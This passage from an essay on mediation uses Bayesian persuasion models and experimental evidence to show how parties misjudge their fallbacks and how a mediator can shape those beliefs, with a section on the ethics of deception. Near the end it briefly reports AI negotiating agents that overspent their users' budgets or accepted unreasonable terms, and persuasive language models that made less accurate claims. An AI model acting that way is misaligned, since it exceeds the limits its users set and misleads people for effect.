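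By the laws of probability, the receiver's possible beliefs after seeing the result, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her original belief. In the example, the judge's belief ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%, which averages to her original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can produce any pattern of beliefs that meets this condition.

### Persuading Ana to accept a fixed offer

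Suppose Ana's fallback is either 20 or 60 with equal odds, and neither she nor the mediator knows which. The mediator wants her to accept a fixed offer of 30. With no further information, she expects 40 from refusing, so she refuses.

She will accept if her expected fallback is no more than 30. If q is the chance that it is 60, this requires

20(1 − q) + 60q ≤ 30

which gives q ≤ 1/4. The mediator therefore wants to lower q from a half to a quarter as often as it can. Like the prosecutor, it commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell her:

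- If her fallback is 20, it always reports a bad sign.
- If her fallback is 60, it reports a bad sign one time in three and otherwise tells her that she has 60.

Out of six cases, three have a fallback of 20 and three have a fallback of 60. All three cases with a fallback of 20 produce a bad sign, as does one with a fallback of 60. After a bad sign, the chance that the fallback is 60 is therefore one in four, and Ana accepts. She accepts in four of the six cases.

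The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

| What the mediator does | How often Ana accepts | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her nothing | Never | 40 |
| Always tells her the truth | Half the time | 45 |
| Uses its best rule | Two thirds of the time | 40 |
| Always says 20, and she believes it | Always | 30 |

Under the best rule, a quarter of those who accept had a fallback of 60 and lose 30 each. The other three quarters had a fallback of 20 and gain 10 each, so on average those who accept break even. Ana's belief is calibrated, and the offer is individually rational at the interim stage but not always ex post. Knowing the truth would have been worth 5 to her on average, but the mediator's rule gives her none of that benefit.

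A credulous Ana does worse. The mediator tells her that her fallback is 20 whatever it finds, so she always accepts 30 and gives up a fallback worth 40 on average, an average loss of 10. A Bayesian Ana's scepticism limits what the mediator can do, because she knows how often a bad sign will be misleading.

Two features of the best rule hold more generally. The receiver is certain of the facts whenever she does what the sender least wants, so Ana refuses only when she knows she has 60. When the receiver does what the sender wants, she is only just willing to. If Ana strictly preferred to accept after a bad sign, the mediator could report bad signs a little more often and still persuade her.

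### When a Bayesian principal is harder to exploit

Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to find the sender's best result from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The sender can split the original belief into others that average back to it, and so can reach any point on a straight line joining two points of the graph. In Ana's case, the mediator succeeds if q is at most 1/4 and fails if q is higher. The line from success (1) at q = 1/4 to failure (0) at q = 1 has a height of 2/3 at q = 1/2, which is the acceptance rate we found.

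A sender gains nothing from choosing what to disclose if its expected payoff is linear in the receiver's belief. This holds for a mediator that has to divide money by the Nash solution. If Ana's expected fallback is b, she receives 40 + b/2, which is linear in her belief. With no information, b is 40 and she gets 60. With full information, she gets 50 or 70, which also averages 60. A mediator that favours Ben can make Ana's terms vary, but if she is Bayesian and there is always a deal, she gets 60 on average under any disclosure rule.

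A free mediator also has little reason to persuade Ana. To get her to accept 30, it needs the rule above, and Ben then gains 50 in two thirds of cases, or about 33 on average. If it offers her 40 and tells her nothing, she always accepts and Ben gains 40. The mediator still takes the whole surplus for Ben, but through its choice of terms.

Persuasion becomes valuable to the mediator again when the parties might otherwise not agree. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 to divide. Ana's fallback is 60 or 110 with equal odds, so she expects 85. Ben's fallback is 20, so the two expected fallbacks add up to more than 100 and they reach no deal. A mediator that is rewarded for each agreement must still apply the Nash solution, but it can commit to a rule for what it tells Ana that lowers her expected fallback to exactly 80 in five cases out of six, which is just low enough for a deal. Telling her the truth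 would produce a deal in only half of all cases. However, Ana and Ben would each be better off by 5 on average with the truth, because the additional deals happen when Ana's fallback is actually 110.

The model assumes that the sender cannot distort or hide the result after seeing it. The prosecutor has a legal duty to report it. A mediator might be similarly bound if it commissions an independent valuation and both parties receive the report, though it still chooses the valuer and the questions. But a mediator that learns Ana's fallback in private and then decides what to say is not bound in this way. If it found 60, it would be tempted to report a bad sign every time instead of one time in three. A Bayesian Ana would expect this and refuse the offer, so the mediator would do worse than if it could bind itself to a partly honest rule.

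The model also assumes that both sides start with the same probabilities. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies persuasion when the starting probabilities differ. In that case, a mediator can gain even under the Nash solution. Suppose Ana's disagreement payoff is equally likely to be 20 or 60, and the mediator knows this, but Ana thinks the chance of 60 is only one in four. She expects 30 and receives 55. Learning the truth would raise her share to 60 on average, so a mediator that favours Ben says nothing. If she instead thinks the chance is three in four, she expects 50 and receives 65. The mediator then helps Ben by investigating and telling her the result, which lowers her share to 60 on average. A mediator can therefore favour Ben without lying, by informing Ana only when she is too optimistic.

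### Self-serving bias in negotiations

Human mediators often lower a party's view of its case on purpose. They may point out weak evidence, ask how a judge would see the case, or add up the cost of a trial. This would make matters worse for Ana, who already underestimates her fallback, but it may make an agreement possible when a party overestimates its fallback.

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's fallback is what the court would award, minus the cost of getting to a judgment. A plaintiff who expects too large an award overestimates their own fallback, as does a defendant who expects too small an award. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge the facts in one's own favour, tends to make both sides too optimistic about how they would do in court.

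Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a series of experiments on this bias. Subjects play the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of material and know that a judge has decided on an award after reading it too. They then guess the award and are rewarded for being close. On average, plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much as defendants.

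An unusually optimistic subject might also be a difficult negotiator for other reasons, so a link between bias and impasse doesn't prove that one causes the other. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer dealt with this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing when subjects learned their roles. Some learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses (Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006). The idea was that people find it easier to read a case in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. Babcock and colleagues reported that subjects who learned their roles late showed no self-serving bias and were better at settling.

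The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Again, subjects who knew their roles first settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. They found that the way subjects weighed the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the effect of knowing their roles.

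More facts do not necessarily remove the bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who failed to agree faced a costly strike, and the strikes lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair outcome were more biased. Background information about the dispute made the bias worse. This fits the conclusion of *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A mediator who only gives both parties more documents may be giving them more information to evaluate selectively.

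Professional advisers do not reliably correct a party's error either. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found lawyers and law students to be overconfident on average when they represent one side. This matters because, according to research cited in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), a lawyer's estimate of the chance of winning is the most important influence on whether to settle.

### Asking parties to list their weaknesses

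Babcock and colleagues then tested a way to reduce the bias. They paired 98 business students as plaintiffs and defendants, and the results partly determined the students' course grades. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both sides made sealed offers, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees if the offers did not overlap. If they never settled, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560.

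Before negotiating, subjects in about half the pairs read a short note. It warned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. It asked the subjects to think about the weaknesses in their own case and write them down.

| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
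| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Subjects who listed the weaknesses in their own cases still disagreed about the award, but the defendant was now as likely as the plaintiff to guess the higher amount.

Across both groups, the average gap between the guesses was $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. According to Autor, each side paid $25,000 in fees if they never settled, so an immediate settlement would save them $50,000 in total. After one failed round, they could save only $40,000. A gap of $41,800 would then exceed the savings, so the two sides would believe there was no surplus to share, even though both would have been better off settling.

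Nine of the 26 pairs that did not list weaknesses failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 that did. Because the sample is small and Hippel and Hoeppner found a weaker effect in the related experiment, the true benefit of listing weaknesses may well be smaller than this difference suggests. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that real disputes involve considerations missing from their experiment, such as a defendant's interest in setting a precedent, and that subjects may have behaved as they thought the experimenters expected.

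In an earlier experiment, Babcock and colleagues found that warning people about the bias changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements. Subjects expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Writing down their own weaknesses requires people to look at evidence they would otherwise ignore. The lists also stayed private, so nobody could gain by writing a misleading one. Babcock and colleagues suggest that courts could use the method in settlement conferences and in the mediation that many already require.

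### Optimism about things other than the fallback

Parties can fail to agree for reasons other than a mistaken belief about their fallback. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave 190 subjects an easy or a hard quiz. The easy quiz made people overestimate how well they had done compared with others, and the hard one made them underestimate it. Pairs then bargained over 39 Swiss francs if they had ranked well together and 20 if they had not. Everyone knew that both would get nothing if they failed to agree within ten minutes.

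After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard one. Among the overconfident pairs, 28% failed when the sum was only 20 francs, but all agreed when it was 39, and most split it evenly. The subjects were right about their fallbacks, so a mediator who corrected only those beliefs would have had nothing to correct. They were wrong about how much they had contributed, and overconfident subjects felt entitled to more.

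The parties can also disagree about what is fair even when both know the fallbacks. In Kohnz (2006), *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. A player with a good fallback may think it fair to split the surplus equally after each receives their fallback, while one with a poor fallback may prefer to split the whole sum. Kohnz finds that such differences do not prevent a deal if the proposer understands them. Talks can break down when the proposer wrongly assumes the other player shares her view and so offers too little. A mediator could then help by telling the proposer what the other player thinks is fair, without changing what either player believes about their own fallback.

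### The debate over pressure and deception

Mediators disagree about how far they may go. The mediator Rick Weiler suggested in a post that tough and even abusive mediators might get better results. Bond (2019), responding in *Mediator = Manipulator?*, found this repulsive and rejected the view that a settlement justifies any means of reaching it.

Bond argues that a mediator is already manipulating the parties when they ask about the alternatives to an agreement, or summarise the issues and leave out something unhelpful. He notes that "manipulate" can mean to manage something skilfully, or to control people by unfair means, especially for one's own advantage. He accepts the first meaning as a description of mediation and asks when it turns into the second.

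The question about alternatives matters most for Ana because it directs her attention to her fallback, and the way the mediator asks it can raise or lower her estimate of the fallback's value. Asking "What would you do if this failed?" might remind her of an option she had forgotten. Asking a series of questions about everything that could go wrong would probably make her more pessimistic.

Some practitioners are more tolerant of deception, at least by the parties. Krivis (2007), in *The truth about deception in mediation*, describes it as the raw material that drives negotiation in litigated cases. He says society tolerates limited uses of it but warns that it often has drawbacks. *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (2018), workshop materials from the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, includes an item on the ethical limits of "acceptable deception", which implies that some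 deception is acceptable.

Experienced lawyers may expect some bluffing and discount it, as the Bayesian Ana does, but someone without a lawyer may not. Colorado Lawyer's *From Gladiators to Counselors* raises this problem for court-ordered mediation, where many parties have no lawyer and know little about the process. It discusses what standard of truthfulness the mediator should require, and suggests that the fairness of a tactic depends partly on the participants' experience. In our example, a credulous Ana loses 10 on average from a misleading statement that does not sway a sceptical one.

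Keeping the parties in separate rooms can also make deception easier. Coben (2015), in *Barnacles, Aristrocracy and Truth Denial*, contrasts the ideals of self-determination and neutrality with this practice in litigated cases. Each party then depends on the mediator for much of what it hears about the other. A mediator that favoured Ben could tell Ana that her prospects were poor and Ben that his were excellent, without either hearing what the other was told. In the earlier example, where Ana believed her fallback was 10 and Ben believed his was 60, the Nash solution gave Ana 25, which is less than her true fallback.

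A mediator may also propose terms of its own. In *Lying and Mediation*, Weiler (2013) recalls sending the parties what he calls a "double-blind" proposal after an employment case did not settle on the day. In the usual form of this procedure, the mediator suggests a settlement and each side answers in confidence, learning the other's answer only if both accept. A party can then accept without revealing to the other side that it would settle for less. But the mediator has chosen the terms and may have spent the day influencing what each party expects to get if it refuses them, so it may have both kinds of power described at the start of this section.

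### Correction and distortion

Coben and Love (2010), in *Trick or Treat*, propose judging a mediator's intervention by whether it serves a legitimate goal that helps the parties decide for themselves, and whether it disadvantages one side or undermines the integrity of the mediator or the process. They add that an intervention becomes more problematic the more hidden it is.

An honest correction can leave a party with less, so the word "disadvantage" needs some care. Ana's fallback is really 30. The table shows the outcomes under the Nash solution when a mediator changes her estimate of it.

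| Ana's estimate before | Estimate after | Ana receives before | Ana receives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 30 | 30 (no deal) | 55 |
| 85 | 10 | 30 (no deal) | 45 |
| 50 | 30 | 65 | 55 |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

In the third row, the mediator tells Ana the truth and she loses 10, because her optimism had been getting her better terms. In the second, the mediator misleads her and she gains 15, because a deal on these terms is better for her than no deal. So we can't tell from Ana's gain or loss whether the mediator treated her properly.

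The second row gives a mediator the strongest defense of deception, because Ana was heading for an impasse and is better off for having been frightened into a settlement. But if the mediator had told her the truth, she would have received 55. The deception moved 10 from her to Ben, and it was necessary for the agreement only if she would not have believed the truth.

Her estimate was 55 too high before and is 20 too low afterwards. Although it is now closer to the truth, the mediator has still distorted it, because the mediator had no evidence for the lower figure or had evidence against it. A mediator that corrects a party says only what its evidence supports, even if a further push would make an agreement more likely.

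A mediator can say only true things and still be selectively honest, as described earlier, by correcting Ana's optimism and saying nothing about her pessimism. A mediator who wants only accurate beliefs would raise a party's estimate of their alternative as readily as lower it. One could check for this across many parties by looking for cases in which the mediator told someone that their alternative was better than they thought. A mediator who never does this either meets only optimists or favours settlement over accuracy.

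Listing weaknesses raises the same issue. It worked when both sides did it and the litigants were mostly too optimistic. If Ana already believes her fallback is worth 10 when it is worth 30, listing everything wrong with her position might lower her estimate further, and a mediator that favours Ben could ask only her to do it. She would do better to list reasons her alternative might be good. A mediator needs some idea of which way a party is mistaken to choose the right exercise. Otherwise, it can ask both parties for both lists.

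## Evidence on how people misjudge their fallbacks

To help a party that may be wrong about its fallback, a mediator needs some idea of the likely direction of the error. Most of the direct evidence comes from labour markets. A worker's fallback in pay talks is largely the job they could get elsewhere, and official records show what similar workers went on to earn. Workers in low-paying firms tend to be too pessimistic about other employers, while people who expect an outsider to settle a dispute tend to be too optimistic about the result.

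### Employees who judge other jobs by their own

In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked German employees to imagine that they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. Employees were asked whether the new job would pay more, less or the same, and how large any difference would be. Interviewers asked this in 2019 as part of the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of a representative sample of the population. The median employee expected no change in pay, and four in five expected between a 15% loss and a 12% gain.

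Checking these answers requires a measure of the true fallback, which nobody can observe while a worker stays in their job. As a proxy, Jäger and colleagues matched 558 respondents to administrative records and looked at coworkers who had recently lost their jobs at the same firm and found full-time work elsewhere. The records do not include reasons for leaving, but Germans who quit must wait 12 weeks for unemployment benefit, so a leaver who received benefit sooner had probably not left by choice. Many firms had only a few such leavers, so the researchers adjusted the less reliable averages towards the overall mean.

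For each extra percentage point that leavers from their firm gained in pay, workers expected to gain only 0.107 points more by leaving (standard error 0.040). If workers knew their fallbacks, they would expect 1 point more. On this estimate, a worker who earns €3,000 a month and could earn €3,300 elsewhere would expect only about €3,030.

Jäger and colleagues call this pattern anchoring, because workers' beliefs stay too close to their current wage. They found it with other measures too. When they predicted each worker's outside pay with a statistical model using many characteristics, the slope was 0.091. When asked where their pay ranked within their occupation, 51% of respondents placed themselves between the 40th and 60th percentiles, where only 20% belonged. Workers estimated their occupation's median wage more accurately, with a slope of 0.47, perhaps because that figure is easier to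 learn.

With a slope of one tenth, we can write a worker's belief roughly as

believed fallback = current pay + 0.1 × (true fallback − current pay)

and the error as

e = 0.9 × (true fallback − current pay)

An anchored worker is therefore too pessimistic if other jobs pay more than the present one and too optimistic if they pay less. The German data fit the pessimistic case well. Jäger and colleagues ranked firms by how much they pay comparable workers. Workers in firms at the 24th percentile underestimated their outside pay by about 10 percentage points. Workers in high-paying firms were more accurate when judged against the main benchmark, but too optimistic when judged against the benchmark from the statistical model.

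Anchoring matters for the true guarantee because it makes people pessimistic about their fallback exactly when their present terms are worse than that fallback. Suppose Ana and Ben renegotiate an agreement that gives her 20 and him 80, when their true fallbacks are 30 and 20. If both anchor as strongly as the German workers, she believes her fallback is 21 and he believes his is 74. They see a surplus of 5 and settle on 23.5 for her and 76.5 for him. If both had known their true fallbacks, she would have received 55. If they kept renegotiating this way, she would not get more than her true fallback of 30 until the fourth round.

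### How employers can profit from anchoring

A low wage can keep workers from discovering that it is low. Jäger and colleagues show this in a model where firms post wages and do not bargain. Some workers, the "experts", learn at no cost what every firm pays and move to the best-paying one. The "amateurs" must pay a cost c to find out. An amateur's estimate of the highest wage on offer is a weighted average of the true highest wage and the amateur's own, with a weight of γ (gamma) on their own. Leaving aside any general optimism or pessimism, the amateur searches only if

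(1 − γ) × (highest wage − own wage) > c

Suppose the best firm pays 100 and finding this out costs 1. If γ is 0, the amateur searches whenever their wage is below 99. If γ is 0.9, they perceive only a tenth of the gap between their wage and 100, and stay for any wage of at least 90. Their employer can therefore pay them 9 less without losing them. Firms that cut wages lose their experts, so in the model some firms pay the full competitive wage and others pay less and employ only amateurs.

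The mistake costs these workers money even though nobody has bargained with them or told them anything false. A firm gives its amateurs misleading evidence simply by paying them little.

### How much of the error is about pay

The size of this error is open to dispute. In *Why Workers Stay*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) surveyed nearly 10,000 full-time German workers and asked what each would earn in a similar position at three firms drawn at random from a list of 30 large employers. Most workers expected their pay to differ between the firms. The expected pay differences, averaged over workers, had a correlation of 0.42 with the firms' actual pay premiums and 0.54 with their median pay. Workers also said they would be more likely to apply to the firms they thought paid more.

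Caldwell, Haegele and Heining report in the online appendix to *Why Workers Stay* that 18% of surveyed workers knew exactly what their current job would pay when they applied, and another 27% had a rough idea. A further 29% knew roughly what the industry or region paid, and 26% knew little or nothing.

These findings are compatible with anchoring. A correlation shows whether workers rank firms correctly, which they could do while underestimating pay at all of them. Someone who expects 2,000, 2,100 and 2,200 from firms that would pay 3,000, 3,100 and 3,200 has the order and the differences right but underestimates each firm by 1,000. The correlations also come from estimates that pool many workers, so individual mistakes partly cancel. Well-known large employers are also probably easier to judge than the job a worker would end up with.

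Caldwell and colleagues caution that answers to earlier surveys may depend on the order of the questions, and that asking about finding a job within some period mixes what other firms pay with the chance of getting an offer from them. They find that workers at low-paying firms receive fewer offers than comparable workers at high-paying ones, so some of these workers' apparent pessimism about pay may reflect an accurate view of their chances of an offer. The benchmark in Jäger and colleagues' study counts only leavers who found full-time work, so it could overstate what a worker who had to leave could expect. This alone seems unlikely to reduce a slope of 1 to 0.1, but it makes the 10-point figure less certain.

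A fallback also includes more than pay. In the survey by Caldwell and colleagues, workers ranked hypothetical job offers against staying where they were. Even when the offer came from a firm they had said they might apply to, 39% preferred staying to moving for a 20% raise. The choices imply that moving costs a typical worker the equivalent of 7% to 18% of annual pay. Asked why people are reluctant to move, respondents cited a general dislike of change, working conditions and social ties before pay.

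Suppose a worker earns 100, could earn 110 elsewhere and would find moving as bad as losing 12. Leaving is then worth 98 to her. If she anchors on her current pay and thinks other jobs pay 101, she believes leaving is worth only 89. This error of 9 changes nothing if the fallback matters only as an exit, because she would stay for 100 either way. But if her pay were set to give her and her employer equal gains over their fallbacks, the same error would lower it by 4.5. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that preferences explain most of workers' reluctance to move, but this does not show how much false beliefs lower the pay of workers who stay and bargain.

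### What workers say they would do with better information

A link between beliefs and behavior does not show which causes which, because workers who never intend to move may not bother to learn what other firms pay. Jäger and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in 2022 with 2,468 full-time employees in Germany. All estimated the average wage of workers with the same occupation, gender, age group, region and education. A random half then saw the true average beside their own wage and their guess.

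Workers who saw the figure for similar workers' pay raised their estimate of what they could earn elsewhere by about 4.9 points for every 10 points by which they had underestimated that figure. If they had already known what similar workers earned and had good reasons to think their own prospects were different, seeing the figure should have had little effect.

The experiment also changed their plans. The table shows the estimated effect of raising a worker's belief about outside pay by 10 percentage points.

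| Stated intention | Change |
|---|---|
| Probability of quitting | +2.6 points |
| Probability of looking for another job | +2.2 points |
| Probability of asking for a raise | +4.0 points |
| Size of the raise requested | +1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Pay cut that would make them quit | no clear change |

The average worker in the control group put their chance of quitting at 23%, so an increase of 2.6 percentage points would mean about 11% more quits. Jäger and colleagues estimate that correcting workers' beliefs would raise quits by about this much at firms at the 24th percentile of pay.

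The effect on requested raises is small compared with what the bargaining formula predicts. If pay followed the Nash solution with equal weights, a belief 10 points higher would bring 5 points more pay. Several things could explain the gap. Many of the workers did not plan to ask for anything. For some, the outside jobs may still have been worse than staying. Anbarci and Feltovich also found that bargainers in the laboratory respond to fallbacks less than the formula predicts.

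More importantly, these are intentions people stated minutes after seeing a chart. Nobody followed the workers to see whether they quit, asked for a raise or received one. The experiment is good evidence that a simple fact can change what people believe about their fallbacks, but much weaker evidence about how much they gain from that change.

### What happened to people's pay

Two field experiments with job seekers went on to observe their jobs and pay. A job seeker's fallback is to turn down an offer and keep searching, so their reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept, is a good measure of what they believe this fallback is worth.

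For *Wage Expectations and Job Search* (2026), Altmann, Mahlstedt and colleagues invited everyone receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark in October 2023 to take a survey, and included 9,247 respondents in the experiment. Each participant estimated what similar people had earned on returning to work, with similarity based on seven characteristics, including previous pay, industry and time out of work. A random half then learned the true average. The researchers used official registers to track employment, hours and earnings in both halves.

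On average, the job seekers overestimated the wages of similar people by only 2%, but individual errors were large. A quarter guessed more than 15% too high, a fifth guessed more than 15% too low, and only about a tenth came within 2.5% of the truth. They also anchored on their previous wage, with a slope of 0.49, though less than the German employees did on their current one. Anchoring was stronger among people who faced a pay cut, and it made them too optimistic. In Denmark, people who return to work earn 9% less on average than before they lost their jobs.

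The next table shows how the information affected the two groups with the largest errors, compared with similar people who did not receive it.

| | Too optimistic by over 15% | Too pessimistic by over 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected next wage offer | −3.8% | +5.2% |
| Reservation wage | −1.6% | +3.9% |
| Employment rate over three months | +3.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Employment rate over six months | +3.9 points | no clear change |
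| Hourly wage in the new job | about 3% lower | no clear change |

The results for the optimists are close to what bargaining theory predicts for someone who demands too much. When they learned the truth, they asked for less, found work more often and earned slightly less per hour, although the fall in hourly wages was not quite statistically significant. They also searched harder, looking at 26% more job advertisements in the week after the survey. Overall, losing their optimism seems to have raised their total earnings over six months by about 9%, though this estimate is also statistically uncertain.

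The pessimists demanded higher wages, yet found work sooner at about the same hourly wage. This is more surprising, because higher demands should have made it harder to find work or brought them better pay. Altmann and colleagues attribute this to where they looked for work. Pessimists who learned that they could earn more became less willing to commute or move, and applied closer to home. In Denmark, an application within one's own municipality is more than twice as likely to lead to a job as one outside the wider region. All the additional jobs were in the job seekers' own municipalities, and the gains went mainly to people who had previously been applying further away.

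So the information helped the pessimists, apparently by leading them to different employers rather than by getting them better terms from the same ones. A party that undervalues its alternatives may also choose the wrong people to negotiate with. The Ana and Ben example leaves out this mistake because Ana can deal only with Ben.

Jiang and Zen (2023), in *Information Asymmetry in Job Search*, did find an effect on pay. Before the recruiting season, 1,110 final-year students at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the salaries of recent graduates in their subject. A random half then saw the actual figures. In the jobs students later reported accepting, total pay was 1.28% higher for each 1% by which the information had raised their reservation wage. The students who raised their demands also seemed less likely to have a job by the summer, but that estimate was too imprecise to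 rule out no effect.

The Berkeley evidence is weaker than the Danish evidence because the students reported their own salaries, only 531 of them answered the second survey, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on pay runs from 0.30% to 3.73%. The two studies' results also differ less than they seem to. Jiang and Zen's estimate combines students who learned good news with students who learned bad news. When Altmann and colleagues pooled all their job seekers in a similar way, realised wages also moved in the direction of the news. But their separate estimate for pessimists, the people in Ana's position, shows no gain in hourly pay.

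Neither study observed the negotiations, so neither can show how employers and workers divided the gains from a match. A worker's error could reach the employer through a stated salary expectation. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) report in a separate paper on bargaining that most German workers state one before they receive an offer. As in the earlier example where Ana speaks first, a pessimist who does this lets the employer know that a low offer may be enough.

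### Errors about the range of outcomes

On average, the Berkeley students underestimated the median salary by only 1.5%. But 79% of them underestimated the salary at the 25th percentile, and 62% overestimated the one at the 75th. Nine in ten overestimated the gap between these two salaries, and the average student overestimated it by 153%.

An error about the range of offers matters because someone who is searching can turn down a bad offer and wait for a better one. Suppose Ana can refuse a first offer but must take the second, and each offer is equally likely to be 40 or 60. She will accept a first offer of 60 but refuse 40, because the second offer will be 50 on average. Her fallback is therefore worth 55. Now suppose she thinks that offers are equally likely to be 20 or 80. She is still right that the average offer is 50, but she expects to receive 80 half of the time and 50 otherwise,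 so she values her fallback at 65, which is 10 too high.

Jiang and Zen derive the same effect in their model, and their experiment supports it. Students who learned that salaries varied less than they had thought lowered their reservation wages, apart from any effect of correcting their beliefs about the median. A mediator who tells a party only what people in its position get on average may therefore leave part of the party's error uncorrected.

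### Clauses that make the fallback look worse

Workers may also misjudge their fallbacks because they have signed a noncompete clause, which forbids an employee to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Courts in some American states, including California, will not enforce most such clauses against employees, but employers there still put them in contracts.

In *Subjective Beliefs About Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe their noncompetes are enforceable even when they are not. Employees who mistakenly believed this also thought their employer was more likely to sue them if they joined a competitor. Prescott and Starr conclude that the belief probably causes employees to forgo better jobs.

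Such a belief could put Ana in case B from earlier, where she underestimates her fallback. She could earn 60 at a competitor, but she thinks a clause that is actually void limits her to a job in another industry at 30. Her employer can benefit from the clause without mentioning it during the talks, and she is unlikely to discover her mistake if she never applies to the competitor.

Prescott and Starr also told some employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. This changed what the employees believed and what they said they would do, but those who learned that their noncompete was unenforceable still considered it when deciding whether to take a new job.

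Part of what remained may not be a mistake. An employer can sue over a void clause, and defending the case takes time and money even if the employee wins. If Ana expects to lose 15 on average this way, leaving for the competitor is worth 45 to her instead of 60. Some employees may also feel bound by what they signed, even if a court would not enforce it. A mediator who tells Ana the clause is void corrects her view of the law, but should not assume her fallback is now worth the competitor's full salary.

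As in the German experiment, the evidence is what employees said they would do, not observed job moves or wages. The findings support the claim that a contract can make a fallback look worse than it is, but they don't give a precise estimate of how much employees lose as a result.

### Optimism about an impasse

Outside the labour market, the evidence points more towards optimism. A party that refuses a reasonable settlement may overestimate what it will get without one, but it may also enjoy taking risks. Suppose Ana will get either 60 or nothing, with equal chances, if there is no settlement, and she refuses every offer below 35. She may wrongly believe that her chance of winning is about 58%, or she may know that it is 50% and like the gamble, so we can't infer optimism from her refusal alone.

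Dickinson (2009), in *The Effects of Beliefs Versus Risk Attitude on Bargaining Outcomes*, measured both beliefs and risk attitudes in a bargaining experiment with an uncertain impasse outcome. The average subject disliked risk, which by itself should favour settling, but was optimistic about the impasse outcome. Optimism made disputes more likely.

This optimism is the opposite of what Jäger and colleagues found in low-paying firms, but it agrees with the lawsuit experiments on self-serving bias. Laboratory subjects bargain for small sums and have little experience of the outcome they are predicting, so the size of their optimism may differ in other settings. The direction of the effect still matches the prediction for the money case.

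### When to expect pessimism and when to expect optimism

The studies differ in what people had to estimate. The German employees were comparing their job with others they had not looked at closely, and their current wage was the obvious starting point. People who start from their current terms will be pessimistic if they could do better elsewhere and optimistic if they could not. This also accounts for the Danish job seekers' optimism, since many of those who had earned high wages no longer had such good prospects.

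In the lawsuit experiments, the fallback depended on how someone else would judge the party's own case, and people gave more weight to the arguments that favoured them. Workers thinking about what other firms pay have fewer such arguments to weigh, though they may have plenty when thinking about how much they deserve. We should therefore expect more optimism when a fallback depends on the merits of a claim, and more pessimism when it depends on opportunities that the party has not explored. This is an inference from a few studies, none of which tested it directly.

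The other side may also influence what a party believes about its fallback, and it usually has more reason to encourage pessimism than optimism. An employer, for example, has reason to make a worker doubt her chances of finding another job. A party's own adviser may have reason to encourage optimism, for example if a lawyer wins a client by promising a large award.

Opportunities to learn should reduce errors of both kinds. The unemployed Danes, who had reason to find out what jobs paid, anchored less than the employed Germans. Altmann and colleagues suggest that new information, or the fading importance of the old wage, may explain the difference. But employed workers seem to learn slowly about pay elsewhere. Jäger and colleagues also found anchoring among fairly recent hires and workers in high-turnover firms, who should have heard more about other employers.

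Researchers and mediators may also get a false impression of which error is more common, depending on which negotiators they see. Suppose Ana's true fallback is 50 and Ben's is 20, and that people in Ana's position are equally likely to believe their fallback is 10, 50 or 90. Their beliefs are right on average, but only those who believe 10 or 50 reach a deal. Someone who studied only the signed agreements would therefore find that people underestimate their fallbacks by 20 on average, while someone who studied only the failed talks would find that they overestimate them by 40.

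Similar sorting may explain part of the pattern in Germany, because workers who know that their firm pays badly are more likely to leave, while the pessimists stay. Mediators will therefore meet a higher share of optimists than the population has when they are called in after talks break down, and a higher share of pessimists when they review long-standing agreements. Experience in one setting could be a poor guide to the other.

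### AI negotiators and persuaders

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues had AI agents negotiate purchases on behalf of buyers and sellers. Some agents got much better deals than others, and some spent more than their user's budget or accepted unreasonable terms. Overspending differs from Ana's error because an agent that breaks a limit its user set can leave the user worse off even when the user's beliefs are correct.

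Other experiments measure how AI systems change people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But these conversations were about politics, and we know of no study that measures whether an AI changes a user's estimate of their own fallback. Such a study would have to ask people, before and after they talked to the system, what they expected to get without a deal, and compare both answers with a benchmark like the German or Danish records.

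## Rules that protect a party whose beliefs may be wrong

A mediator can sometimes guess whether a party overestimates or underestimates its fallback, but seldom by how much, so it usually cannot replace Ana's estimate with the right figure. It can instead choose a rule that depends less on her estimate, or one that lets her correct a mistake later. The law also allows a party to undo some agreements, mainly when the other side has misled it.

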